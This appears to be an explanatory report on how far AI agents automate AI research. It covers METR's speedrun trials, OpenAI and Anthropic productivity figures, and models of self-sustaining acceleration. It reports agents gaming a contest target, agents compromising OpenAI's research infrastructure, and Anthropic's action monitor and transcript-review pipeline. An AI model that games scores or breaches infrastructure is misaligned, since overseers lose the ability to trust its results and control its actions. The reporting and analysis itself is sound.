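The code in Anthropic's speed test had plenty of room for improvement. For a later study, METR (2026) chose a problem that people had already worked on extensively, the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

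METR first estimated how much human labor an improvement takes. Two of the most active contributors recalled spending about 140 hours, mostly on ideas that failed, to set six records that together gave a 9.8% speed-up. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates to match the contributors' accounts. It settled on about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The true cost could be much higher, because this figure excludes outside research that inspired some of the records and the roughly 500 hours one contributor spent thinking and chatting about ideas.

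Six AI models started from record 78, which trains the model in 85.56 seconds, with up to $10,000 each and 32 chips for experiments. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labor would buy an improvement of about 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their code.

Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions will eventually get one that looks faster by chance. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. If none of them had helped and the measured times had varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3%, the best would still have looked about 0.9% faster, nearly as much as GPT-5.5 really achieved. METR therefore ran every claimed improvement more than 40 times, and a laboratory that relies on automatic scores has to repeat its measurements in the same way.

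METR summarizes each model by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would have made equal progress. Below that budget, the agent makes more progress for the same money. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5, and zero for the two models that found nothing. These values depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. METR also thinks its setup wasted money, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubts that a cheaper setup would have raised the total improvement much.

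People still judged the results afterwards. METR asked the contest's maintainer which changes were worth adopting. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The contest score measured speed on one small model, and the maintainer cared about more than that. The maintainer's favorite was one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way to load the training data. Others exploited the contest's exact target, for example by switching off part of the training once the model had almost reached it. Much of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs", which helps this model but is less useful for others.

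### Low apples and high apples

Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, have a simple model of why agents do well at first and then stall. A robot and a person pick apples from the same tree. The robot is cheaper to run but reaches only the lower branches. If *λ* is the share of apples within its reach, *x* is the money spent on each picker, and *r* is how fast that money finds apples, the share still on the tree is

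$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

where *H* stands for the human and *A* for the agent. Both can clear the low apples, but only the human term appears in the second part, so no amount of spending on agents touches the high ones.

In an illustrative example, a program has 100 possible improvements of equal value, 40 of which agents can find. If spending is measured in thousands of dollars and *r* is 0.1 for people and 1 for agents, the first $1,000 spent on people finds about 10 improvements and the first $1,000 spent on agents finds about 25.

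| Budget | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone | Found by the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| $5,000 | 40 | 39 | 52 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 63 | 71 |
| $20,000 | 40 | 86 | 89 |

In the example, a test with a budget of $1,000 would show agents outperforming people by more than two to one. The laboratory would still need its researchers, because agents working alone stop at 40 improvements however many copies run. Cunningham and Shetty explain that one agent may do as much as a person does in a week, but two agents don't do two weeks' work because both find the same improvements. The best plan in the example is to spend about $1,800 on agents and the rest on people.

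Breaking a human record can be even more misleading. Suppose people have spent $20,000 and found 86 of 100 possible improvements. AI agents can quickly find about five of the remaining 14, which raises the total to 92. The laboratory can then truthfully announce that AI has beaten the best human result. People would have needed to spend about $5,100 more to reach 92. But if the same agents had started from the original program, they would never have found even half as many improvements as people did.

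In spring 2026 Cunningham and Shetty guessed, from a loose reading of the evidence, that agents could make progress on an optimization problem equal to between a week and a month of professional work before stalling. METR's test in July gave a lower figure. At 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, Opus 4.8's 1.5% improvement is worth 24 hours, or three working days. However, Record 78 already included some improvements made by AI agents, so some of the easier gains were gone.

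The model leaves out people and agents working together, and human discoveries that put new improvements within the agents' reach. Its sharp limit is also an oversimplification. In METR's runs, the gains of the newer AI models kept growing slowly as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling of spending adding roughly as much as the one before. An agent with this pattern can keep making progress, but further gains soon become very expensive.

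### What newer models have added

Each new generation of models should find harder improvements, and later trials on a related contest fit that. In the "optimizer speedrun", contestants may change only the optimizer and its settings (Bakouch, 2026, *the era of (auto) research*). The optimizer is the part of the program that adjusts the model as it learns. In *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Prime Intellect reports its results from 153 autonomous runs with 18 models. Lower scores are better, and the starting point scores 3,290 while the human record is 2,600.

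| Model | Best score | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

None of them beat the human record. Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap in a day and kept improving after that, closing another 41% in a run lasting almost nine days.

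A model that starts well behind a published record may catch up partly by remembering published improvements. When METR started some earlier runs from an old NanoGPT record, the models used improvements that contributors had found later, and one wrote that it would apply known ones. Fable 5 may also have remembered some of the improvements that moved it toward the human record, in which case 82% overestimates what it can discover. METR mostly avoided this problem in its later runs by starting from a recent record, and when it asked the models about later records, none of them knew any.

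### Research questions that no program can score

Most research questions have no ready-made score for judging an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested such questions in two projects, in which agents did all the engineering but experts rejected the resulting papers. The questions came from two unpublished papers by human researchers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personalities that language models can take on, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and separate credit for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agents' paper on a conference scale from 1 to 6, giving the first a 2 and the second a 1.

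The agents began well, with early hypotheses that both graders thought resembled their own first ideas. But they tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data, dropped them within hours, and spent the remaining days defending a much smaller claim. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for couldn't work. Both spent less than half of their $3,000.

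The agents did have something like a score from an AI reviewer, which read each draft and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Its complaints overlapped with many of those the experts made later, but it mixed serious complaints with trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A speedrun agent can see that a change saved half a percent and build on it, but a verdict that stays at "weak reject" from draft to draft doesn't show an agent which changes helped.

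A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced much the same faults, though the agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The faults are therefore less likely to come from a quirk of one model or one piece of software. The sample is still tiny, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions. The lead researchers also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents did better at engineering than the team expected. Nine of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents got past all but one, a bug in the agent software.

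Sakana's AI Scientist, an automated research system, got one of three papers past the acceptance threshold in blind review at a 2025 workshop. But blind review is a noisy test of a paper's quality. When the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a weak paper has a one-in-five chance of getting in, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of at least one acceptance, and need not report the rejections.

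It isn't clear how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions like these. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. The history of the NanoGPT speedrun gives this some support. In April, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by how deep the idea behind each one was. Shallow and moderate ideas accounted for a 21-fold speed-up out of a total of 31-fold, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for the deep ones. But many of the shallow records used techniques invented elsewhere, so these figures leave out the hard thinking behind those techniques. The deep ideas have also been more widely used outside the speedrun. Muon, an optimizer invented for the speedrun, has since helped to train some very large models.

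The four records credited to AI agents all used shallow or moderate ideas, mostly ones that anyone could import from a library or adapt from a paper. METR gives this little weight, because recent human records looked similar and each of the four also credits a person. One agent did find that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its scores to train agents on open-ended research. The experiment with the two papers can't show whether such a reviewer exists, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many questions in AI safety research are vague enough that a result can look convincing and still contain a serious mistake that neither people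 nor AI reviewers notice. If an AI reviewer missed such mistakes, agents trained on its scores would get better at producing convincing but flawed work.

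## Which human steps remain inside the AI companies?

The agents that wrote the two rejected papers worked alone because the experiment required it, but staff inside an AI company can step in whenever an agent goes wrong. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much of their research still needs people. These figures cover far more work than any outside trial, but nearly all of them are self-reported, and each company chose what to measure and what to release.

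### How OpenAI counts agent labor

OpenAI measures agent labor in agent-workdays of eight running hours each. In mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents had run for less time than the people had worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* puts the August figure at 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, including the time of agents that other agents started.

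Running time is a poor measure of output, though. Staff increasingly use agents to monitor training runs, and an agent that watches a run for eight hours can add a full workday to the total, even though a person would check the run only a few times and do other things in between.

The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of agent time a day at the prices outside customers pay, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, the typical research employee's agents produced 124 times as much output as in December. OpenAI calls everyone in its research organization a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, so these figures cover more than the people who design experiments.

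OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether its agents had succeeded at tasks researchers delegated to them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, so in those cases the agents were still research tools.

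The classifier left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably makes the agents look better than they are, because agents do best on research tasks with clear outcomes. OpenAI nonetheless announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The interventions are consistent with that description, since interns also get corrected while they work.

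### What agents finished alone by October

In November OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration*, subtitled "The jagged frontier", which reports how often agents completed tasks without help. These rates are not comparable with the September ones, which counted a task as successful even if somebody had helped.

| Time a person would need | Agents succeeded alone, March 2026 | October 2026 |
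|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates differ even more between kinds of work. OpenAI gives the figures for launching and monitoring runs and for writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The figures for broader categories come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and those for technical questions and training environments come from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

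| Kind of work | Agents succeeded alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Suppose a project consists of five of these steps: building an environment, launching a run, monitoring it, analyzing the results and writing them up. If an agent's failures at each step are independent, it would complete all five unaided about 3% of the time. If it succeeded at each step 90% of the time, it would finish 59% of such projects. Independence is a crude assumption, but the calculation shows how an agent can do well at most of the steps and still almost never complete a project.

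A failed task also takes up human time. Suppose a researcher delegates a task that would take her six hours. She needs 45 minutes to write the assignment and check the result. If the AI fails, she always notices and does the task herself from the beginning.

| Tasks the agent finishes | Her average time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.0 hours | 1.0 |
| 35% | 4.7 hours | 1.3 |
| 80% | 2.0 hours | 3.1 |
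| 90% | 1.4 hours | 4.4 |
| 100% | 45 minutes | 8 |

With these invented hours, delegation gains her nothing at the March success rate and about 30% at the October rate. More than half of the eventual gain comes after the agent reaches 80%, because the few remaining failures then take up most of her time. Checking time matters just as much. If checking took her two hours instead of 45 minutes, even the October rate would save her almost no time.

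Real researchers do better than this because they can correct nearly finished work and learn which tasks not to delegate. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed the tasks they hand over as the models improved. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' progress if staff moved on to harder tasks, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the companies' own data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's benchmark results to newer models are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an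 expert in the particular code could be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. Naam blames the benchmarks because they consist of tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, unlike much of a company's work.

### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts the company's AI research by how independently Claude does it, using an Epoch AI scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Raj's *AI is now building AI* both describe the levels that matter most here. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

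Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of it. Anthropic found no measured area at AL5, where Claude would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a person. Claude can do a great deal at AL4, but it isn't research labor in the sense used here because a person supervises it.

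The index gives shares of work, not the hours people spend on it. The last column uses invented figures to show why the difference matters. It assumes that people still do 80% of each task below AL3, 35% at AL3 and 5% at AL4.

| Level | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 | Part people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Below AL3 | Just under 10% | 80% |
| AL3, AI collaborates | About 64% | 35% |
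| AL4, AI leads | 26% | 5% |
| AL5, no human | 0% | 0% |

The human share would be about 32%, which by Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at 3.2. If all the AL3 work moved up to AL4, the human share would fall to 12.5% and the cap would rise to 8. Almost two thirds of the remaining human time would then go into the tenth of the work that was below AL3 from the start. A jump in the share of work that Claude leads, like the one from 1% to 26%, can therefore make less difference than it seems to.

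Anthropic says it used its own Claude models to rate how much of the work Claude had done, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Those records may overstate the agents' share, because an agent leaves a transcript of everything it does, while a researcher who works out over lunch why an experiment failed may write down only the conclusion. Comparing the February and August figures is safer than relying on either one alone, provided that Anthropic's staff didn't change how they record their work in between. Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly and to let outside evaluators monitor key metrics.

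### Steps people do because AI does them worse

Many of the remaining human steps exist only because AI isn't good enough at them yet. Choosing what to work on is the clearest case. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a very small fraction of the text that agents produced. This is weak evidence by itself, because choosing a research direction can take one sentence, while the code to test it may run to thousands of lines.

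OpenAI also asked specialists where the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from, and they mostly credited people. According to the Russian article, specialists in safety and in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behavior, said that people had come up with all the main ideas and models had helped carry them out. Specialists in pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, said they had developed some solutions with OpenAI's agent Codex, and one said that Codex had suggested important ideas.

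People may overrate their own contributions, and it isn't obvious who should get credit for an idea that emerges from a long exchange with an agent. But the answers agree with a view from Anthropic. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish reports that METR's evaluators concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. One pre-training specialist at OpenAI claimed to have a better sense than the AI of which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

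People also judge the results. OpenAI's staff think they are better than AI at assessing code, data and scientific writing. TechRadar reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

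The low success rates for engineering are more surprising, because agents did well at engineering in the trials with automatic scores and even in the two rejected projects. This is probably because those trials started from self-contained problems. Inference code at a large company has to work with much other code, on thousands of chips, for reasons that may not be written down. A badly launched training run also wastes computing power, so people have a reason to stay involved even when the agent would have succeeded alone.

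Some human engineering steps have already disappeared. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal channel for technical support also fell, and OpenAI doesn't know of any other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Researchers used to wait for a colleague to help with a broken experiment. Now an agent often fixes it, though a researcher still runs the project.

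### Steps people keep on purpose

OpenAI states that people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. An AI agent could make such a decision today, at least in the sense of recommending an option and carrying it out. People keep this decision because they want control over what happens next, so better AI doesn't automatically remove this step.

OpenAI used that control in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that trained its models and restored it with more restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 7, it restricted work on Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack capabilities.

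In the following week, chip allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads that OpenAI analyzed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss and implies that total use fell by only about 2%. Holding back one model didn't hold back the laboratory's research as a whole, because researchers quickly found other uses for the chips. How much they lost depends on how good those other uses were, which the allocation figures don't measure.

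Such a pause delays more progress as research speeds up. If AI doubles the pace, a two-week pause delays as much progress as a four-week pause used to. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that, on the day OpenAI published its September figures, the company's chief scientist argued that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed.

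Other steps that people keep on purpose take very little time. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. It blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

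If each of those 50 took an hour, little more than one full-time employee could handle them. Because the review comes after the agents have acted, they don't have to wait for it. A company can keep people involved without slowing its research much, but only by letting machines choose what people review. At this scale, it would be impossible to return to having a person approve every action in advance.

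Safety research also adds human work. OpenAI documented 77% more workweeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, the largest absolute increase among its major research areas. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from researchers who moved from other work. Hours that agents free up in one area may therefore go into supervising and studying the agents, and the human share doesn't include that work.

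### More agents than progress

By October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 workdays of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5 earlier, according to the Russian article. The median researcher's daily use had risen to $2,400 from just over $600 in August, and use at the 90th percentile had reached $23,000. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but it calls the real productivity gain unclear.

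Model progress sped up much less. The usual measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025. Epoch AI puts the general trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year, so OpenAI was about 17% faster. The two trends cover different periods and different models, so even that difference is uncertain.

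Anthropic's figures are more dramatic and have changed quickly. In August, its public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two but described a speed-up above two as plausible. METR computed 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

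METR then made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on about eleven weeks of work with access to internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

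| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per researcher, OpenAI | About 11-fold |
| Median daily spending on agents, August to October, OpenAI | About 4-fold |
| Code shipped per engineer, Anthropic | 8-fold |
| Rise in the capabilities index, OpenAI compared with Epoch AI's general trend | About 1.2-fold |
| Rise in the capabilities index, Anthropic compared with its own past | About 1.9-fold |

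According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff learned at Anthropic that most of the speed-up came from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, though they saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. If METR is right, a company has nearly doubled its pace of improvement with people still involved in every measured area of its research. That is strong evidence against the strict form of the threshold claim, which predicts almost no gain until the last human step is gone.

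There are several reasons to doubt the 1.9 figure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzes the data, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their real abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Naam thinks that much of the public acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and agents are best at improving whatever a program can score, so progress on the index could be faster than progress on other work.

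The cause is uncertain too. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. They leave open how much came from AI. Spending on staff or experiments could have grown faster even if training compute did not.

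Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considered these polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR had already criticized an Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and the way it framed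 its questions.

The poll and the index need not contradict each other, though. If AI made staff 12 times as fast at 46% of the work that determines progress and left the rest alone, Amdahl's formula would give a 1.7-fold speed-up overall. The overall speed-up could also be 1.7-fold if people overestimated their gains and AI helped a little with everything.

### Where the extra agent time goes

One explanation for the gap between agent labor and progress is that human steps limit output. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Someone running 16 agents can give each at most half an hour in an eight-hour day, even with no meetings and no time spent thinking about anything else. The frequent interventions and Anthropic's trouble with code review also suggest that human steps limit output.

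Computing power may also limit research. The average OpenAI researcher who runs experiments ran more of them in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its supply of chips also grew a great deal, and that compute could become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Chips seem to have been scarce already that month. When restrictions on Astra freed up some, researchers moved most of them to other models within a week. If people had been the main limit, many of those chips would probably have sat idle until someone thought of an experiment. But staff may have filled them with work they would not otherwise have bothered to run.

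METR found no evidence of a bottleneck, in experiment compute or elsewhere, that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The finding also doesn't show that chips are plentiful, since a laboratory can keep progressing even if every researcher wants more of them.

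The third explanation is that most of the added labor isn't worth much. One estimate of its value comes from OpenAI, which asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

The model of labor and compute from the earlier calculation can turn these answers into output. With an elasticity of 1 between the two, and with the 59% and 41% shares from OpenAI's reported 2024 spending, the remaining output after each loss would be

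$$0.7^{0.59} \approx 0.81 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6^{0.41} \approx 0.81$$

Together, the two sacrifices would therefore reduce a team's output by 19%. If staff considered this an even trade for keeping the agents, then the agents raise a team's output by about 23%, the same increase as adding 67% more people.

The two answers may match closely by luck, since they come from separate hypothetical questions and the spending shares are two years old. The result also depends on the chosen elasticity. Still, 23% is near the 17% by which OpenAI's capabilities index outpaced the general trend, and far from an 11-fold increase in labor. If 5.7 agent-workdays help a team as much as 0.67 of a researcher's workday, then an agent's eight-hour shift is worth a little under one hour of a researcher's time.

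Agents may produce only an hour's worth of useful output per shift because they mostly watch training runs, repeat failed attempts and write code that nobody needs. They may also produce good work that goes unread, or good ideas that no chips are free to test. Staff answers about a whole team's agents can't separate these possibilities, but a comparison between researchers might. The heaviest users at OpenAI spend about ten times as much on agents as the median researcher. If they finish hardly any more research with the same chips, the agents' work is of little use or the researchers have no time to use it. If they finish much more, the rest of the staff could also get more done by using agents more.

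## Would automated research make AI progress sustain itself?

METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But a company can double its pace once and then stay at that speed. Acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up the next one enough to keep the pace rising without new staff or chips.

This threshold is different from the removal of the last human step, though the two are easy to confuse, as Good did in his 1965 argument. Forecasts also cover different events. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark's forecast of a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously, which is a forecast about automation. They also cite a 2025 METR survey about effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The median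 expert saw a 20% chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) saw an 8% chance. This second forecast is about speed, and companies could in principle triple the growth rate by buying more chips, without any feedback from AI.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when training a model of a given ability takes less computing power. By their figures, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They define acceleration as a rise in the percentage growth rate of this efficiency.

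Better algorithms affect the search for further ones in two ways. Researchers can build on them, but they have also used up some of the easy discoveries. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Cunningham and colleagues express these effects as elasticities, which here means the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. (The elasticity of substitution used earlier is a different quantity.) Their condition is

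$$\varepsilon_{\text{ideas}} + \varepsilon_{\text{research}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability}} > 1$$

The first term measures how existing algorithms directly affect the rate at which researchers find improvements. It can be negative if good ideas run out quickly. The second measures how AI capability affects that rate, and the third measures how better algorithms affect AI capability. Multiplying the last two gives the strength of the feedback through AI.

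The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. Once efficiency has doubled, the next doubling requires an increase twice as large, so research has to produce improvements twice as fast to complete it in the same time. Suppose the first term is 0.2, the third is 1, the first doubling takes six months, and the laboratory never adds staff or chips. The sum is 0.7 if AI capability has an effect of 0.5 on research, and 1.2 if the effect is 1.

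| | Sum of 0.7 | Sum of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 7.4 months | 5.2 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 4.5 months |
| Fourth | 11.2 months | 4.0 months |
| Time for a thousandfold improvement | 15 years | 2.9 years |

In the right-hand column, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than four years, which is a sign that the formula must stop applying before then. In the left-hand column, progress continues but slows, even though AI helps throughout.

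The condition for self-sustaining AI progress does not include whether people take part in research. Scarce human labor reduces the effect of AI capability on research, but the effect can still be large enough to meet the condition while people remain involved.

### How the estimates compare with the threshold

To test the condition against data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into one quantity, research effort, and rearrange the formula into three factors:

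$$\text{return to research} \times \text{gain per index point} \times \text{index points per unit of progress} > 1$$

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are estimated to have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, and one unit of progress, a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms, adds about 6.5 points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, each index point must therefore increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

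They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three factors about 0.56.

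If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, the index rises by about seven points. At 9% per point, this makes research about 1.9 times as productive. But with a return of 1, research effort has to triple for efficiency to triple again the next year, so companies must supply the remaining factor of 1.6 with more people and chips. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining when AI can supply the full threefold increase.

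The 9% could easily be too high. It relies on engineers' estimates of their own gain, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Anthropic's later Slack polls gave the same gain, but for a newer model that presumably scores more than 16 points above 3.7 Sonnet. Even an accurate figure would describe people's tasks, and labor is only one input to research. To meet the threshold over 16 points, research would have to become about 12 times as productive.

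It is an average, so it could also be too low for the most recent models. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the sixteen points, the recent figure would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing.

The return to research is no better known. The next table keeps the 9% and the tripling of research effort and changes only the estimate of algorithmic progress. All the growth rates come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues list.

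| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Product of the three factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.21 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.47 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | All parts of development | 0.64 |
| 10 times | All parts of development | 1.18 |

Under the fastest estimate, AI progress would already be sustaining its own acceleration. Faster growth in research effort would lower the product, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of compute used for internal coding suggests that one part of that effort has been growing quickly. In a METR note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the nine economists on the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 0.56 is mainly useful for identifying which measurements are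 missing.

### What full automation would add

When AI does all the research, a laboratory whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The last two factors multiply to about 1, leaving only the return to research. Eth and Davidson studied this case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume a fixed supply of chips, so all further progress comes from software.

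The simplest example measures research in papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| | Progress fizzles | Progress explodes |
|---|---|---|
| Papers needed for doublings 1, 2 and 3 | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
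| AI researchers at work | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
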